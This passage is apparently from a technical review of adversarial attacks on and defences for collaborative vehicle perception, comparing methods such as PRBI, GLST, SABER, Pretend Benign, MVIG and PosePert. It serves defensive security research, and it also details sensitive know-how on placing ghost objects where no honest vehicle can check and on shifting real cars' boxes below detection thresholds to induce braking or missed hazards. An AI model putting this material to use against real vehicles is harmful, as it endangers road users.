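If a box's score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the box hardly moves, with an IoU of 0.95, its loss is 0.05. If the score falls to 0.3 and the IoU is 0.5, the loss is 1.0. The test averages the loss over the boxes that the victim found by itself, so an extra box adds little or nothing to the loss. This lets an honest participant reveal hidden cars without penalty. However, a ghost is also an extra box, so catching ghosts depends mainly on the second test.

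That test subtracts the victim's own fused feature map from the feature map fused with the participant's data, and passes the difference through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it. Zhao and colleagues train the autoencoder only on differences between honest vehicles, so it should rebuild those well and make larger errors on differences caused by an attack.

MADE turns each test result into a p-value by ranking it among results from honest scenes:

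p-value = (1 + number of honest results at least as large) / (1 + number of honest results).

If 9 of 999 honest results are at least as large as the participant's, its p-value is 0.01. MADE rejects the participant if either p-value is at most α/2 or both are at most α, where α is the false positive rate the designer will accept. That rate holds only if the current traffic resembles the honest scenes. Even then, at α = 5%, with three honest collaborators and ten frames a second, MADE would falsely reject a collaborator 1.5 times a second on average. A working system would need a lower α or evidence from several frames.

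The tests used a PGD attack based on Tu and colleagues' objective, without the term that creates ghosts. The remaining objective rewarded missing and displaced boxes, which is the damage the first test measures. Against this attack, average precision was 1.27% below that of an ideal defender who knew the attackers' identities on the simulated V2X-Sim dataset, and 0.28% below on DAIR-V2X, which was recorded on real roads. The second figure is weaker evidence because each DAIR-V2X scene has only a car and a roadside unit, and the roadside unit was the attacker in every attacked frame. A defence that always rejected the other participant would have matched the ideal defender exactly.

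MADE compares each participant only with the victim, so attackers can't outvote the victim even when they are the majority. But MADE requires an extra fusion and detection for every participant and depends entirely on the victim's own data.

Several of the researchers behind the survey by Hu and colleagues also designed a family of related defences. Like ROBOSAC, CP-Guard (2025) draws groups of participants and compares each group's merged result with the victim's own, but it does not need to know what share of participants are attackers. CP-uniGuard makes the same comparison and adjusts its threshold as conditions change. CP-Guard+ uses a trained classifier to separate honest feature maps from malicious ones. GCP looks for places where a participant's data conflict with the victim's, and also for objects that move abnormally from frame to frame.

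### When the victim's own data may be false

An attacker can also corrupt the victim's own view, for example by firing a laser into its LiDAR. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the victim's view as possibly corrupted too, and uses the previous frame as the reference. The Jaccard similarity between the detections in consecutive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 under untargeted attacks. The paper's method, PRBI (Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference), flags a possible attack when the similarity drops below 0.35.

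It then splits all the vehicles, including the victim, into two groups. It runs the detector on each group's merged features and compares the results with the last reliable frame. Every vehicle in a group gets a pass or a fail along with the group. From these results, PRBI estimates the number of attackers as

m = log₂(all results / passes).

The formula comes from random grouping. If each vehicle joins a group with probability one half, the group contains none of the k attackers with probability about 1/2ᵏ. The estimate is therefore one attacker if half the groups pass and two if a quarter pass.

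In the next suspicious frame, PRBI rounds its estimate m down and puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group. If the estimate is too low, an attacker remains in the other group, both groups fail, and the estimate rises. If it is high enough, the other group passes and the estimate falls. PRBI uses a statistical test to decide when the estimate has settled. Until then, the victim uses only vehicles that have passed at least once. If none has, PRBI keeps splitting the groups until it finds one that passes.

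The tests used V2X-Sim, with one to four attackers among five vehicles and three kinds of untargeted gradient attack. A check here is one extra round of fusion, detection and comparison:

| Attackers among five | ROBOSAC, checks per frame (maximum) | CP-Guard's sampling (maximum) | PRBI (maximum) | Frames until PRBI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.89 (19) | 4.79 (6) | 2.00 (2) | 2.25 |
| 2 | 10.36 (39) | 6.60 (8) | 2.35 (4) | 2.77 |
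| 3 | 8.29 (46) | 7.59 (8) | 2.61 (6) | 3.36 |
| 4 | 4.73 (17) | 8.00 (8) | 2.86 (8) | 4.27 |

ROBOSAC's average number of draws is close to the number expected for a search that tries to find all the honest participants among five. With one attacker, only one of the five possible groups of four contains no attacker, so the search should take five draws on average. With two attackers, only one of the ten possible groups of three contains none, so it should take ten.

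PRBI identified every attacker in all four settings. It wrongly accused 6% of honest vehicles when there were two attackers and none otherwise. A majority of attackers does not defeat it, because the vehicles don't vote. However, it takes much longer with larger groups. With the share of attackers held constant, the estimate took about 100 frames (10 seconds at ten frames a second) to settle for 15 vehicles and up to 500 frames (50 seconds) for 20.

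PRBI improves detection accuracy less than it improves speed. With two attackers among five vehicles and V2VNet fusion, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 across the three attacks was 0.70 with PRBI, 0.68 with CP-Guard's sampling and 0.64 with ROBOSAC. It was 0.56 for the victim alone and 0.81 for honest collaboration. The paper's results show that PRBI recovered between 79.4% and 86.9% of the lost precision, averaged over two IoU thresholds. The abstract wrongly presents these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack.

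PRBI also assumes that the first frame is correct, so it still depends on trusted data. If an attacker was already consistently sending false data when the system started, that data could become the reference, and honest vehicles would then fail the comparison. The results tables don't separately report PRBI's performance when the victim's own data are false, although PRBI was designed for that case.

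A single ghost is a bigger problem because it barely changes the similarity. If two consecutive lists of 20 boxes have a similarity of 0.8, adding one ghost to the second list lowers it only to about 0.77, far above the alarm threshold. Yet one ghost in the victim's lane is enough to make the victim brake. This is a counterexample to Yu and colleagues' argument that missing an attack is tolerable if the similarity stays high, because the attack has not affected perception much. Their argument may hold for an attack that scatters small errors over the scene. The proof that the estimate settles on the right number also requires any group with an attacker to fail the similarity check, and a group with a single ghost would usually pass.

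### Several attackers and fusion driven by confidence

Some systems, such as Where2comm, save bandwidth by sharing only the parts of the feature map that seem important. *GLST* argues that this helps an attacker because altered cells that look important are sent first and get more weight in the fusion, and because the receiver has fewer other cells for checking one vehicle's data against another's.

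The defence, Global-Local Structural Trust, gives each participant three scores:

- The global score falls with the average distance between its feature map and everyone else's, much as in LUCIA. The victim gets the smallest distance found in the group, so the defence never distrusts it most.
- The local score uses only places where the victim has strong features but is unsure whether there is an object. It measures how far the participant's features lie from a consensus, which is the victim's own map in groups of up to three and a trust-weighted average in larger groups. The largest differences count extra, so that a small altered area doesn't disappear in the average.
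- The structural score compares the pattern of activity in those places with the pattern in the victim's map.

The defence then scales the participant's attention weights by a weighted sum of the three scores, in which the local score counts for half. Because the scores are added, one unstable score can't remove an honest participant's influence, as it could if they were multiplied.

The tests ran three attacks against Where2comm on OPV2V: untargeted PGD; BIM, a similar gradient attack; and Pretend Benign, Lin and colleagues' attack on places where the victim has little evidence of its own. The table omits BIM because the defence results for it cover only a single attacker. Without an attack, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.91.

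| Attack | Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend Benign | 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Pretend Benign | 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Pretend Benign | 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Pretend Benign | 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| PGD | 1 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| PGD | 2 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| PGD | 3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
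| PGD | 4 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Of the three, LUCIA works best against a single attacker, but it is nearly useless against two because its fixed amount of distrust is split between them. With two Pretend Benign attackers, LUCIA's average trust was 0.68 for honest participants and 0.62 for attackers. GLST separated the two groups much more clearly, with averages of 0.32 and 0.02.

Each attacker in these tests optimised its own perturbation without knowing the others', so the results don't cover attackers who plan together to look alike. Such attackers could pull the consensus towards themselves, and the defence would then depend on those of its parts that use the victim's map directly.

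It is also unclear how much honest vehicles still help when attackers are in the majority. With four attackers, GLST's average precision was about 0.50 at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.7. Xu and colleagues' PointPillar detector scored 0.60 on OPV2V at the same threshold without any sharing. Their detector was stronger in general, so the comparison is rough, but the victim might have done as well by ignoring all the other vehicles. The GLST evaluation doesn't include a no-sharing baseline. It also measures only average precision, not how often the defence detects attackers or wrongly accuses honest vehicles, and it reports no running times to support the description of the defence as lightweight.

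### Keeping a record for each participant and object

All of these defences except GCP and PRBI judge every frame afresh. MATE, a trust estimator published by Spencer Hallyburton and Miroslav Pajic in 2025, builds up a score over time for each participant and each tracked object. It compares what a participant reports with what that participant should be able to see. Confirmed reports raise its trust, while omissions of visible objects and unsupported reports lower it. Each score has the form

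trust = a / (a + b),

where a is the accumulated evidence in favour and b the evidence against.

In such a record, true reports about other objects can keep a participant's trust high while it lies about one. Suppose a participant reports ten objects in every frame, nine real and one a ghost. If a and b both start at 1 and every report counts equally, the participant's trust after ten frames is 91/102, or 0.89. More frames don't help, because the trust only moves towards 0.9. If the victim kept a separate record for the ghost, the trust in that record would be 1/12, or 0.08, after the same ten frames.

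*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* builds its method, SABER, on this difference. SABER keeps MATE's general score and adds a second one for suspicious pairs of one participant and one object. It finds these pairs with a running total that rises whenever the participant omits an object it should see or reports one that nobody else confirms. The total falls after an ordinary observation but never goes below zero. For example, if a suspicious event adds 1.6, an ordinary one subtracts 0.6 and the limit is 5, four suspicious events in a row mark the pair as suspicious. When errors are only occasional, the ordinary observations between them bring the total back down.

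SABER then compares the participant's reports about that object with the other participants' reports. It excludes the participant's own reports and its past influence on SABER's trust in the others, so that an attacker can't corroborate an object it fabricated. SABER weights each observation in proportion to |2q − 1|, where q is the trust that the object exists according to the others. The weight is zero when they are evenly split and largest when they agree. A participant's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score for any pair under assessment, and SABER flags the participant when that trust falls below 0.1.

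The method works directly on shared object lists. When participants share features instead, the receiver must first run the detector's final layers separately on each participant's feature map to get a list of boxes. This adds one run of those layers per participant, and the researchers don't report the running time.

They tested SABER on 688 cases from OPV2V scenes with three to five vehicles. In each case, ten honest frames came before ten attacked ones. The table shows the share of attackers flagged at the end of the attack, followed by the share of honest participants flagged, when the attacker targeted one object:

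| Attack | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object list, car left out | – | – | 97.2% / 14.5% | 90.3% / 3.5% |
| Object list, ghost added | – | – | 11.4% / 10.1% | 100% / 5.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' feature attack, car hidden | 3.9% / 3.5% | 30.0% / 27.7% | 94.7% / 26.0% | 85.9% / 1.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' feature attack, ghost added | 1.9% / 1.9% | 27.1% / 27.4% | 34.3% / 20.7% | 87.6% / 1.4% |
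| SOMBRA, car hidden | 4.8% / 3.7% | 90.9% / 3.3% | 97.1% / 26.7% | 85.9% / 1.6% |

MATE catches more removals than SABER, but it wrongly flags many more honest participants and performs poorly against ghosts. When an attacker omits a real car, the omission contradicts a history of confirmed reports. A new ghost has no such history, and MATE counts the attacker's own reports as evidence for it.

LUCIA's false alarms are consistent with its design, which assigns low trust to some participants even when all are honest. With no attacker present, 25% to 27% of honest participants fell below the flagging threshold. Under the SOMBRA attack, most of the distrust shifted to the attacker, and the false alarm rate fell to 3.3%. However, SABER's researchers added the threshold themselves, as LUCIA normally adjusts participants' weights without flagging anyone.

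SABER's advantage over MATE isn't explained by the choice of threshold. For ghosts made with altered features, SABER gave a randomly chosen attacker a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest participant 97% of the time, compared with 63% for MATE and 49% for LUCIA (guessing would give 50%).

SABER needs time to gather evidence. Among ghosts added to object lists, it caught 1.2% of those that lasted five frames, 26.6% of those that lasted seven, and all of those that lasted ten. It caught ghosts made with altered features earlier, flagging 83.0% after five frames. An attacker who kept switching targets would spread the evidence over many records, and the researchers don't claim that SABER can detect such attacks.

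The false alarm rate over long drives is also uncertain because the experiments erased all trust records every 30 frames, or three seconds. Even within that time, the share of honest participants wrongly flagged during attacks that removed objects from object lists rose from 3.1% after five frames to 6.8% after 20.

All the tests had a single attacker. Each participant is checked against the others' reports, so a majority of attackers could make an honest participant look wrong. If three vehicles can see an empty patch of road and two report the same nonexistent object there, the third appears to be omitting a real object. SABER weights reports by past reliability, which would help only if the attackers' earlier reports had already lowered their weight.

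The cases were also favourable to SABER because at least two honest vehicles could see every ghost's position throughout the main attack. The researchers acknowledge that with only one honest observer, SABER may be unable to resolve two conflicting reports. If no honest vehicle can see that position or has seen the object before, SABER has no independent evidence against the ghost.

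## Placing false objects where no honest vehicle can check

Like SABER, every defence that compares reports needs a second observer, because a false object in a place that only the attacker can see contradicts no other report. Two attacks exploit this limit when choosing where to put their errors. Pretend Benign (PB) targets places that the victim cannot check for itself, and MVIG, named after its "mutual view information graph", targets places that no honest vehicle can check.

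### Who could contradict a ghost

In this invented street plan, tall buildings stand on all four corners of a crossroads. The victim waits on the south road, an honest vehicle faces it from the north road, and the attacker is on the east road. A truck blocks the mouth of the west road. The plan shows which of the three vehicles can see each stretch of road.

| West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|
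| Building | North road: victim and benign vehicle | Building |
| West road, behind the truck: nobody | Junction: all three | East road: attacker only |
| Building | South road: victim and benign vehicle | Building |

If the attacker places a false object in the junction, data from two honest vehicles will contradict it. No honest vehicle can contradict a false object on the east road, because it would have to be where the attacker is to see that road. No honest vehicle can see the west road either, but a truck blocks the attacker's view of it, so the victim could question how the attacker detected an object there.

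Blind spots are less useful for hiding objects, because a car that only the attacker can see was already hidden from the victim.

An honest report of a car on the east road would also be the most useful message the victim could receive. Lin and colleagues call this problem "verification asymmetry", meaning that the victim is least able to verify the messages that help it most.

### Imitating a helpful participant

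Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, designed PB to agree with the victim where the victim is sure and to mislead it elsewhere. Honest data confirm, correct or add to what the victim sees, and PB reverses most of these effects:

| What the victim detects by itself | Effect of honest data | Effect of PB |
|---|---|---|
| A clear car | Confirm it | Weakens it, but keeps a recognisable box |
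| A faint car that the merged data support | Strengthen it | Weakens it |
| A faint object that the merged data don't support | Weaken it | Strengthens it |
| Nothing, where the attacker sees a real car | Add it | Suppresses it |
| Nothing, on ground where nobody detects anything | Leave it empty | Adds a ghost |

PB tends to place false objects near the attacker and far from the victim, where an extra detection is most believable. Zhang and colleagues list PB as a spoofing attack, but it also hides real objects.

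To add an object with confidence score s, PB minimises −log s. If the score is a sigmoid of the detector's raw output, as is usual, the slope of this objective with respect to that output is −(1 − s), or −0.99 at a score of 0.01. At the same score, the spoofing objective in Zhang and colleagues' earlier feature attack had a slope of −0.008 for a box with an IoU of 0.8. PB's objective is therefore better suited to creating a false object on an empty patch of road, where scores start low.

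In their 2026 follow-up, Lin and colleagues tested PB on two simulated datasets and on V2V4Real, a set of road recordings from two connected cars. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5 for a V2VNet detector, and how often two defences accepted the attacker. FLD is Lin and colleagues' own defence.

| Dataset | Honest data | PB, no defence | Attacker always rejected | Accepted by ROBOSAC | Accepted by FLD |
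|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| V2XSet | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 96.1% | 92.5% |
| V2V4Real | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 98.5% | 85.7% |

ROBOSAC also missed over 96% of ordinary targeted attacks in SABER's tests, so its acceptance rates are less impressive than they look. PB stands out for how much damage it does without causing a rejection.

PB accounts for what is detected by the victim and in the merged data, but not for where other honest vehicles can see empty ground. Another vehicle's map of free ground might therefore expose its false objects. None of the defences in the follow-up uses such maps, so the results don't show how PB would fare against CAD, which does.

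The original attack was also slow, taking 5.1 seconds to compute one perturbation on OPV2V and at least 1 second on the other datasets. A later version that reuses stored patterns takes 40 to 56 milliseconds, but on OPV2V it lowers average precision only to 0.61.

### Checking a participant against its own past

When there is no second observer, a defence can compare a participant's current detections with its earlier ones. STTrust, by Lin and colleagues, takes a participant's detections from the previous frame, shifts them to account for traffic and the victim's own motion, and measures how well they overlap the current ones. PB's false objects tend to appear suddenly, jump or vanish, which reduces this overlap. STTrust also keeps a trust score for each participant, and accepts a message only if it agrees sufficiently with the victim's view, is consistent over time and comes from a trusted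 sender.

Against the PB attack, STTrust raised average precision to 0.88 on OPV2V, 0.77 on V2XSet and 0.55 on V2V4Real. The V2V4Real result equals the score for always rejecting the attacker, but that dataset has only two cars, so a defence that rejected every message would score the same. GLST reached only 0.59 on OPV2V in these tests, compared with 0.82 against PB in its designers' tests, which used a different fusion model.

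A ghost vehicle that moves smoothly along a hidden road would give STTrust much less to detect. The defence can also discard honest messages at a blind junction. It ignores a new participant until that participant has passed five checks in a row, which takes half a second at ten frames a second. It also rejects messages whose detections overlap too little with the victim's, which may exclude an honest vehicle around the corner that sees almost nothing the victim sees.

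### Learning where the shared view is weak

A place hidden from the victim may still be visible to another vehicle. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore models what the whole group can see. Each vehicle is a node in a graph, described by its position and its map of free, occupied and unknown ground. The attacker reads these maps directly if the defence makes vehicles share them, as CAD does, and otherwise estimates them from the shared feature maps.

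The link between two vehicles carries the mutual information of their maps, which measures how well one map predicts the other:

I = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ].

Here a and b are the states the two vehicles assign to the same patch of ground, p(a, b) is how often that pair occurs, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each state occurs separately. Suppose each vehicle marks half of the ground free and half unknown. If their free halves coincide, I is log 2, or 0.69. If the free halves overlap only as much as expected by chance, I is 0.

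Tao and colleagues treat a high value of I as agreement, but I is also 0.69 when each vehicle sees exactly the half that the other can't, and so neither can check the other. The model would have to use the other information in the graph to tell these two situations apart.

A neural network processes the graph over several frames and predicts a near-future score for each patch of ground. Training raises the score for places near the victim where a ghost would be convincing, and lowers it for places with existing objects or where the vehicles' maps conflict. The resulting scores are high where the group's view is weak. A separate gradient step then creates the ghost.

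Tao and colleagues' theory doesn't fully match their own examples, in which the attack uses places unknown to all the benign vehicles. The theory scores a region by the uncertainty of the group's combined view minus the average uncertainty of the individual views. If every vehicle marks a place as unknown, they all agree, so both terms are zero and the place is classed as safe. The experiments don't depend on the theory, because the network is trained on a different objective.

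### What the headline figures cover

Tao and colleagues trained the network on OPV2V and tested it on separate scenes from Adv-OPV2V. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' earlier feature attack, which doesn't choose its place and time in this way. The table shows the share of attacks that each defence stopped:

| Defence | Ghost, earlier attack | Ghost, MVIG | Hidden car, earlier attack | Hidden car, MVIG |
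|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 83.5% | 32.0% | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| ROBOSAC | 12.0% | 14.8% | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| CP-Guard | 18.1% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| GCP | 12.2% | 13.0% | 15.0% | 14.2% |

The abstract's claim that MVIG reduces defence success "by up to 62%" refers to the fall from 83.5% to 32.0%, so it applies only to ghosts tested against CAD. The other three defences compare whole lists of detections and already missed most single ghosts, so better placement could lower their success only slightly. Placement matters more against CAD because it checks each place separately.

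The abstract also reports 47% lower detection of persistent attacks, in which the attacker carries the ghost into further frames. None of the reductions marked in the results equals 47%. Against CAD, detection was 51% lower when the ghost persisted for one frame (from 98.2% to 48.2%) and 37% lower for three frames (from 100% to 63.2%). Comparing MVIG's ghosts at one frame with the earlier attack's hidden cars does give 47%, but those are different tasks.

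CAD's detection rate against MVIG rose from 32.0% to 63.2% as the ghosts persisted. Driving software is unlikely to act on a ghost until it has lasted several frames, so CAD's detection rate is lowest for the least dangerous ghosts.

The stated speed of 29.9 frames a second is the top of a range that starts at 15.6. Even 15.6 frames a second is faster than a LiDAR that turns ten times a second.

Two other results show the value of a second observer. CAD stopped 90.5% of attacks by blind area confusion, an earlier method that Tao and colleagues attribute to *GCP* (2025). That method considers only the victim's blind spots, but it also causes errors over a wider area, which makes it easier to detect. CAD stopped 15.1% of MVIG's ghosts with one benign vehicle in the group, 32.0% with two and 36.2% with three.

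### Does a distant ghost matter?

Zhang and colleagues argue that blind-spot attacks are harder to detect but have less effect. Nearby objects matter most to driving, but the victim can usually see the ground around itself. Blind spots tend to lie behind other objects, often several lanes away. In the PB scene they present as representative, the nearest error was more than 20 m from the victim.

This is one scene, used to motivate a rival attack on visible objects. PB also prioritizes ghost positions far from the victim, so the distance partly reflects this design choice rather than where blind spots are.

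MVIG gives broader evidence for the trade-off. CAD stopped 40.2% of its ghosts when they had to stay within a zone 15 m across, but only 14.8% with a zone of 50 m. Even in the standard zone, 20 m by 20 m, CAD missed about two thirds of the ghosts. If that zone is centred on the victim, most of it lies within 10 m of it, where honest maps covered 99.9% of the ground in Zhang and colleagues' earlier measurements on the same benchmark. Either the zone lies elsewhere, or CAD missed many of these ghosts for reasons other than gaps in the honest maps.

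At a junction, a ghost's distance from the victim is a poor guide to whether the victim will stop for it. Suppose the victim in the street plan needs five seconds to cross, and traffic on the east road moves at 50 km/h. A car covers 69 m in that time, so the victim has to wait for any car it perceives within 69 m on that road. A ghost 60 m away on the east road therefore stops the victim, while one 20 m away on a parallel road could be harmless. In the MCity recordings, Apollo also stopped for the ghost at the right turn, which was out of the victim's sight.

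This attack would probably do less harm than a removal attack. A false object on a hidden approach road mostly keeps a stopped car waiting, though it could cause hard braking if it appeared after the car had started to cross. An attacker who wanted a collision would have to hide a real car.

### The price of a second witness

The supplement to *Pretend Benign* (2025) suggests that trusted participants could check places where the victim is uncertain. A sensor on a mast at the junction could do this for the east road. It would have to report free ground as well as objects, because a list of objects with no car on it doesn't prove that the road is empty. Somebody would have to install and maintain such a sensor at every blind junction, and the victim would need a reason to trust it more than it trusts a vehicle. If an attacker took over the sensor, the victim would also trust its false reports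 more than a vehicle's.

A cheaper option is to accept a hidden object only if two participants report it, although, as with object lists, this also discards real cars. If each of N honest participants sees a given hidden car with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least two see it is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ − N r (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹.

With r = 0.4, the rule has these effects:

| Honest participants besides the victim | Hidden cars seen by at least one | Seen by at least two | Benefit lost |
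|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% | 75% |
| 4 | 87% | 52% | 40% |
| 6 | 95% | 77% | 20% |

The second row is closest to an average OPV2V frame. Real losses could be larger, because vehicles near each other tend to have the same blind spots.

Average precision doesn't capture most of this loss. In Lin and colleagues' tests, rejecting one participant lowered it by only 0.02 on OPV2V and 0.03 on V2XSet, and slightly raised it on V2V4Real. Most of the objects counted in these scores are visible to another participant, whereas the car on the east road may be visible to only one.

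The victim could instead keep an object that only one participant reports but respond to it more gently, for example by waiting rather than braking hard. It should then doubt the object, not the participant that reported it. Otherwise an honest vehicle would lose trust for reporting objects that only it can see, and Liu and colleagues have shown that attackers can exploit defences that blame the vehicle that disagrees.

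An attacker can still delay a victim that is cautious in this way. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait, the victim should wait whenever the chance that the reported car is real exceeds about 0.1%. Few participants would be unreliable enough for their reports to fall below that threshold. The victim could edge forward until its own sensors cover the east road, as a driver without collaboration would, but it would then lose much of the time that sharing was meant to save.

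## Shifting real objects a little at a time

An attacker doesn't need a blind spot if the false data stay close enough to the truth. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang and colleagues' follow-up from May 2026, describes PosePert, an attack that moves the box of a real car near the victim by up to 0.5 m, without adding or deleting any object. The shift is meant to mislead the tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, and the trajectory predictor, which extends that path into the near future. In a move-in attack, a car in the next lane appears to be cutting in, so the victim brakes for no reason. In a move-out attack, a car that is partly in the way appears to be clear of the lane, so the victim brakes late or not at all.

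Two of the three researchers had tried the idea in a workshop paper, *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang and Mao, 2024). They shifted cars in all three kinds of fusion and measured how far the error spread through the victim's driving software.

### How much free ground a shifted car covers

CAD, the map-based check from Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper, raises an alert when a box covers too much ground that a vehicle has marked as free. For a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide, surrounded by ground that is all marked free, the conflicts are:

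| Change to the victim's view | Free ground covered | IoU with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost on an empty stretch of road | 7.2 m² | 0 |
| Real car moved 0.5 m forward | 0.9 m² | 0.78 |
| Real car moved 0.5 m sideways | 2.0 m² | 0.57 |
| Real car moved 1 m forward | 1.8 m² | 0.60 |
| Real car moved 1 m sideways | 4.0 m² | 0.29 |

Zhang and colleagues put CAD's threshold at about 2.7 m², so it detects the ghost but not the half-metre shifts. They also argue that a 1 m shift stays below the threshold, but this is true only for shifts along the car's length. To make a car appear to change lanes, the attacker has to shift it sideways, which covers more than twice as much free ground per metre.

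The margin also depends on the victim's threshold. The same paper gives 1.7 m² for its experiments, and Zhang and Mao gave about 0.8 m². The largest sideways shift that avoids an alert is 0.68 m at 2.7 m², 0.43 m at 1.7 m², and 0.20 m at 0.8 m². In practice, CAD misses more shifts than this geometry predicts. At 1.7 m², it caught only 4.6% of shifts smaller than 0.5 m. One likely reason is that the vehicles' maps mark only part of the ground beside a car as free.

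### From a shifted box to a braking car

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) lists Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, among those that track objects with versions of the Kalman filter. The filter uses a car's estimated position and speed to predict where the car will be in the next frame. It then corrects the prediction with the new box:

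new estimate = prediction + K · (measured position − prediction).

In one dimension, K lies between 0 and 1. It depends on how much noise the designer expects in the detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) identifies this setting as important for attacks on trackers. If the designer expects little noise, the filter follows each new box closely, including a false one. If the designer expects a lot, the filter relies more on its own prediction and responds more slowly to real changes.

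The tracker also rejects boxes that are too far from the prediction. A common test accepts 99% of genuine measurements. If the expected error has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, this test, applied in one dimension, accepts a box up to 0.77 m from the prediction. It would reject a box that jumped a whole lane to the side but accept one that moved half a metre.

Suppose a car is driving straight ahead in the next lane, and the attacker moves the car's box sideways by 0.17 m, 0.33 m and 0.50 m in three successive frames, a tenth of a second apart. The car then appears to be moving sideways at 1.7 m/s. A predictor that extended this movement for two seconds would put the car 3.3 m to the side, almost a full lane. Even if the tracker estimated only half this speed, the prediction would be off by 1.7 m.

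In every frame, the false box stays within 0.5 m of the real car, however long the attack lasts. The larger error comes from the speed the tracker infers. Zhang and colleagues found that shifts of 0.5 m produced a cumulative tracking error of about 1.4 m, which the predictor turned into an error of 3 to 5 m.

Earlier attacks on single vehicles exploited the same sequence of software. The 2019 attack also used move-in and move-out scenarios, but it tried to pull a track so far away that the real car no longer matched it once the attack stopped. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a physical attack that places objects near a vehicle to mislead trajectory predictors over several frames.

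The 2024 workshop paper measured how much of the effect remains after each stage. In 46 simulated scenarios, the attacker shifted a nearby car for 20 frames. The car's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim in 6.5% of scenarios without an attack and in 80.4% when the predictor received the attacker's chosen positions exactly. Passing those positions through the tracker first cut the figure by about half, to 39.1%, though the tracker wasn't designed as a defence. When the attacker had to produce the shifts through shared data, the figure was 38.3% in late fusion and 26.7% in intermediate fusion.

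### Why a shift is not a removal plus a ghost

An attacker could try to shift a car by hiding it with an existing removal attack and adding a ghost beside it with an existing spoofing attack. This works badly over short distances because the car's real box and the ghost's box overlap. Removal would lower the score of any predicted box that overlaps both, while spoofing would raise it, each in proportion to the predicted box's IoU with that attack's target.

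If the attacker tries to shift a car sideways by 0.5 m, a proposed box halfway between the real and chosen positions has an IoU of 0.76 with each, so the spoofing and removal forces cancel. A proposed box exactly at the chosen position has an IoU of 1 with that position and 0.57 with the real one, so removal cancels more than half of the spoofing force.

Zhang and Mao combined removal and spoofing in early fusion, and gave spoofing priority where both needed to change the same point. In 45.4% of 300 attempts to move a car by 1 m, the resulting box was closer to the chosen place than to the true one. The box's average confidence score fell from 0.53 to 0.21. The conflict between removal and spoofing only partly explains this limited success, because the attacker also can't delete laser points recorded by other vehicles.

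In late fusion, the attacker submits the shifted box with a high score, and duplicate removal deletes the boxes from honest vehicles. This attack worked every time. For intermediate fusion, Zhang and Mao used a single objective to move boxes towards the chosen place, and succeeded in 87.1% of attempts. But they used five gradient steps per frame, and each step took 69 milliseconds, so the attack was several times too slow for a 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle.

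### A synthetic scan and a small network

PosePert does most of the computation in advance. Its perturbation has nearly the same form as that of the earlier feature attack:

δ = M · ( β f(A′) − f(A) + d ).

A is the attacker's unaltered scan, and M limits the change to the area around the target. A′ is a synthetic scan that shows the car at the false position. To make it, the attacker places virtual LiDARs around that position and traces their rays to a 3D model of a car and the ground beneath it. A′ covers the car from all sides, as the combined scans of several real vehicles would. The first part of the network, f, turns A′ into features.

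The factor β amplifies those features because, without amplification, the benign vehicles' data keep the detected box near the object's true position. In one illustration, the box's IoU with the chosen position was 0.31 without amplification and 0.71 with moderate amplification. Stronger amplification lowered the IoU to about 0.6, while the detector's confidence kept rising. Very strong features fall outside the range in the detector's training data, so the detector produces distorted boxes.

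The correction d comes from a small neural network called PertNet. Its inputs are the attacker's original features, the change that the synthetic scan makes to them, and the positions of the real car, the false box and the benign vehicles. The attacker doesn't need anyone else's feature map at the time of the attack. During training, the researchers pass PertNet's output through the victim's perception model, whose parameters stay fixed, and minimise the sum of

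log(1 − IoU(z, zₜ)) + λ · max(0, σ₀ − σ)

over proposed boxes z that overlap both the real position and the chosen position zₜ. The first term falls as a box approaches the chosen position. The second penalises any drop in confidence from its original value σ₀ to σ, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Nothing in the objective tries to remove the car, so the conflict between removal and spoofing doesn't arise.

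The whole computation took about 36 milliseconds per frame on a server with a graphics processor, half as long as a single gradient step. That is fast enough to keep up with even a sensor that turns 20 times a second, although an in-vehicle computer would probably be slower.

Zhang and colleagues tested 300 single-frame cases on OPV2V with each of three fusion models. The detected box reached an IoU above 0.5 with the chosen place in 75.0% of cases on AttFusion, 94.0% on V2VNet and 93.3% on CoBEVT. On real recordings from V2X-Real, the rate was 76.0% with AttFusion. The abstract's figure of over 90% is based on an easier test, in which any increase in IoU with the chosen place counts as a success.

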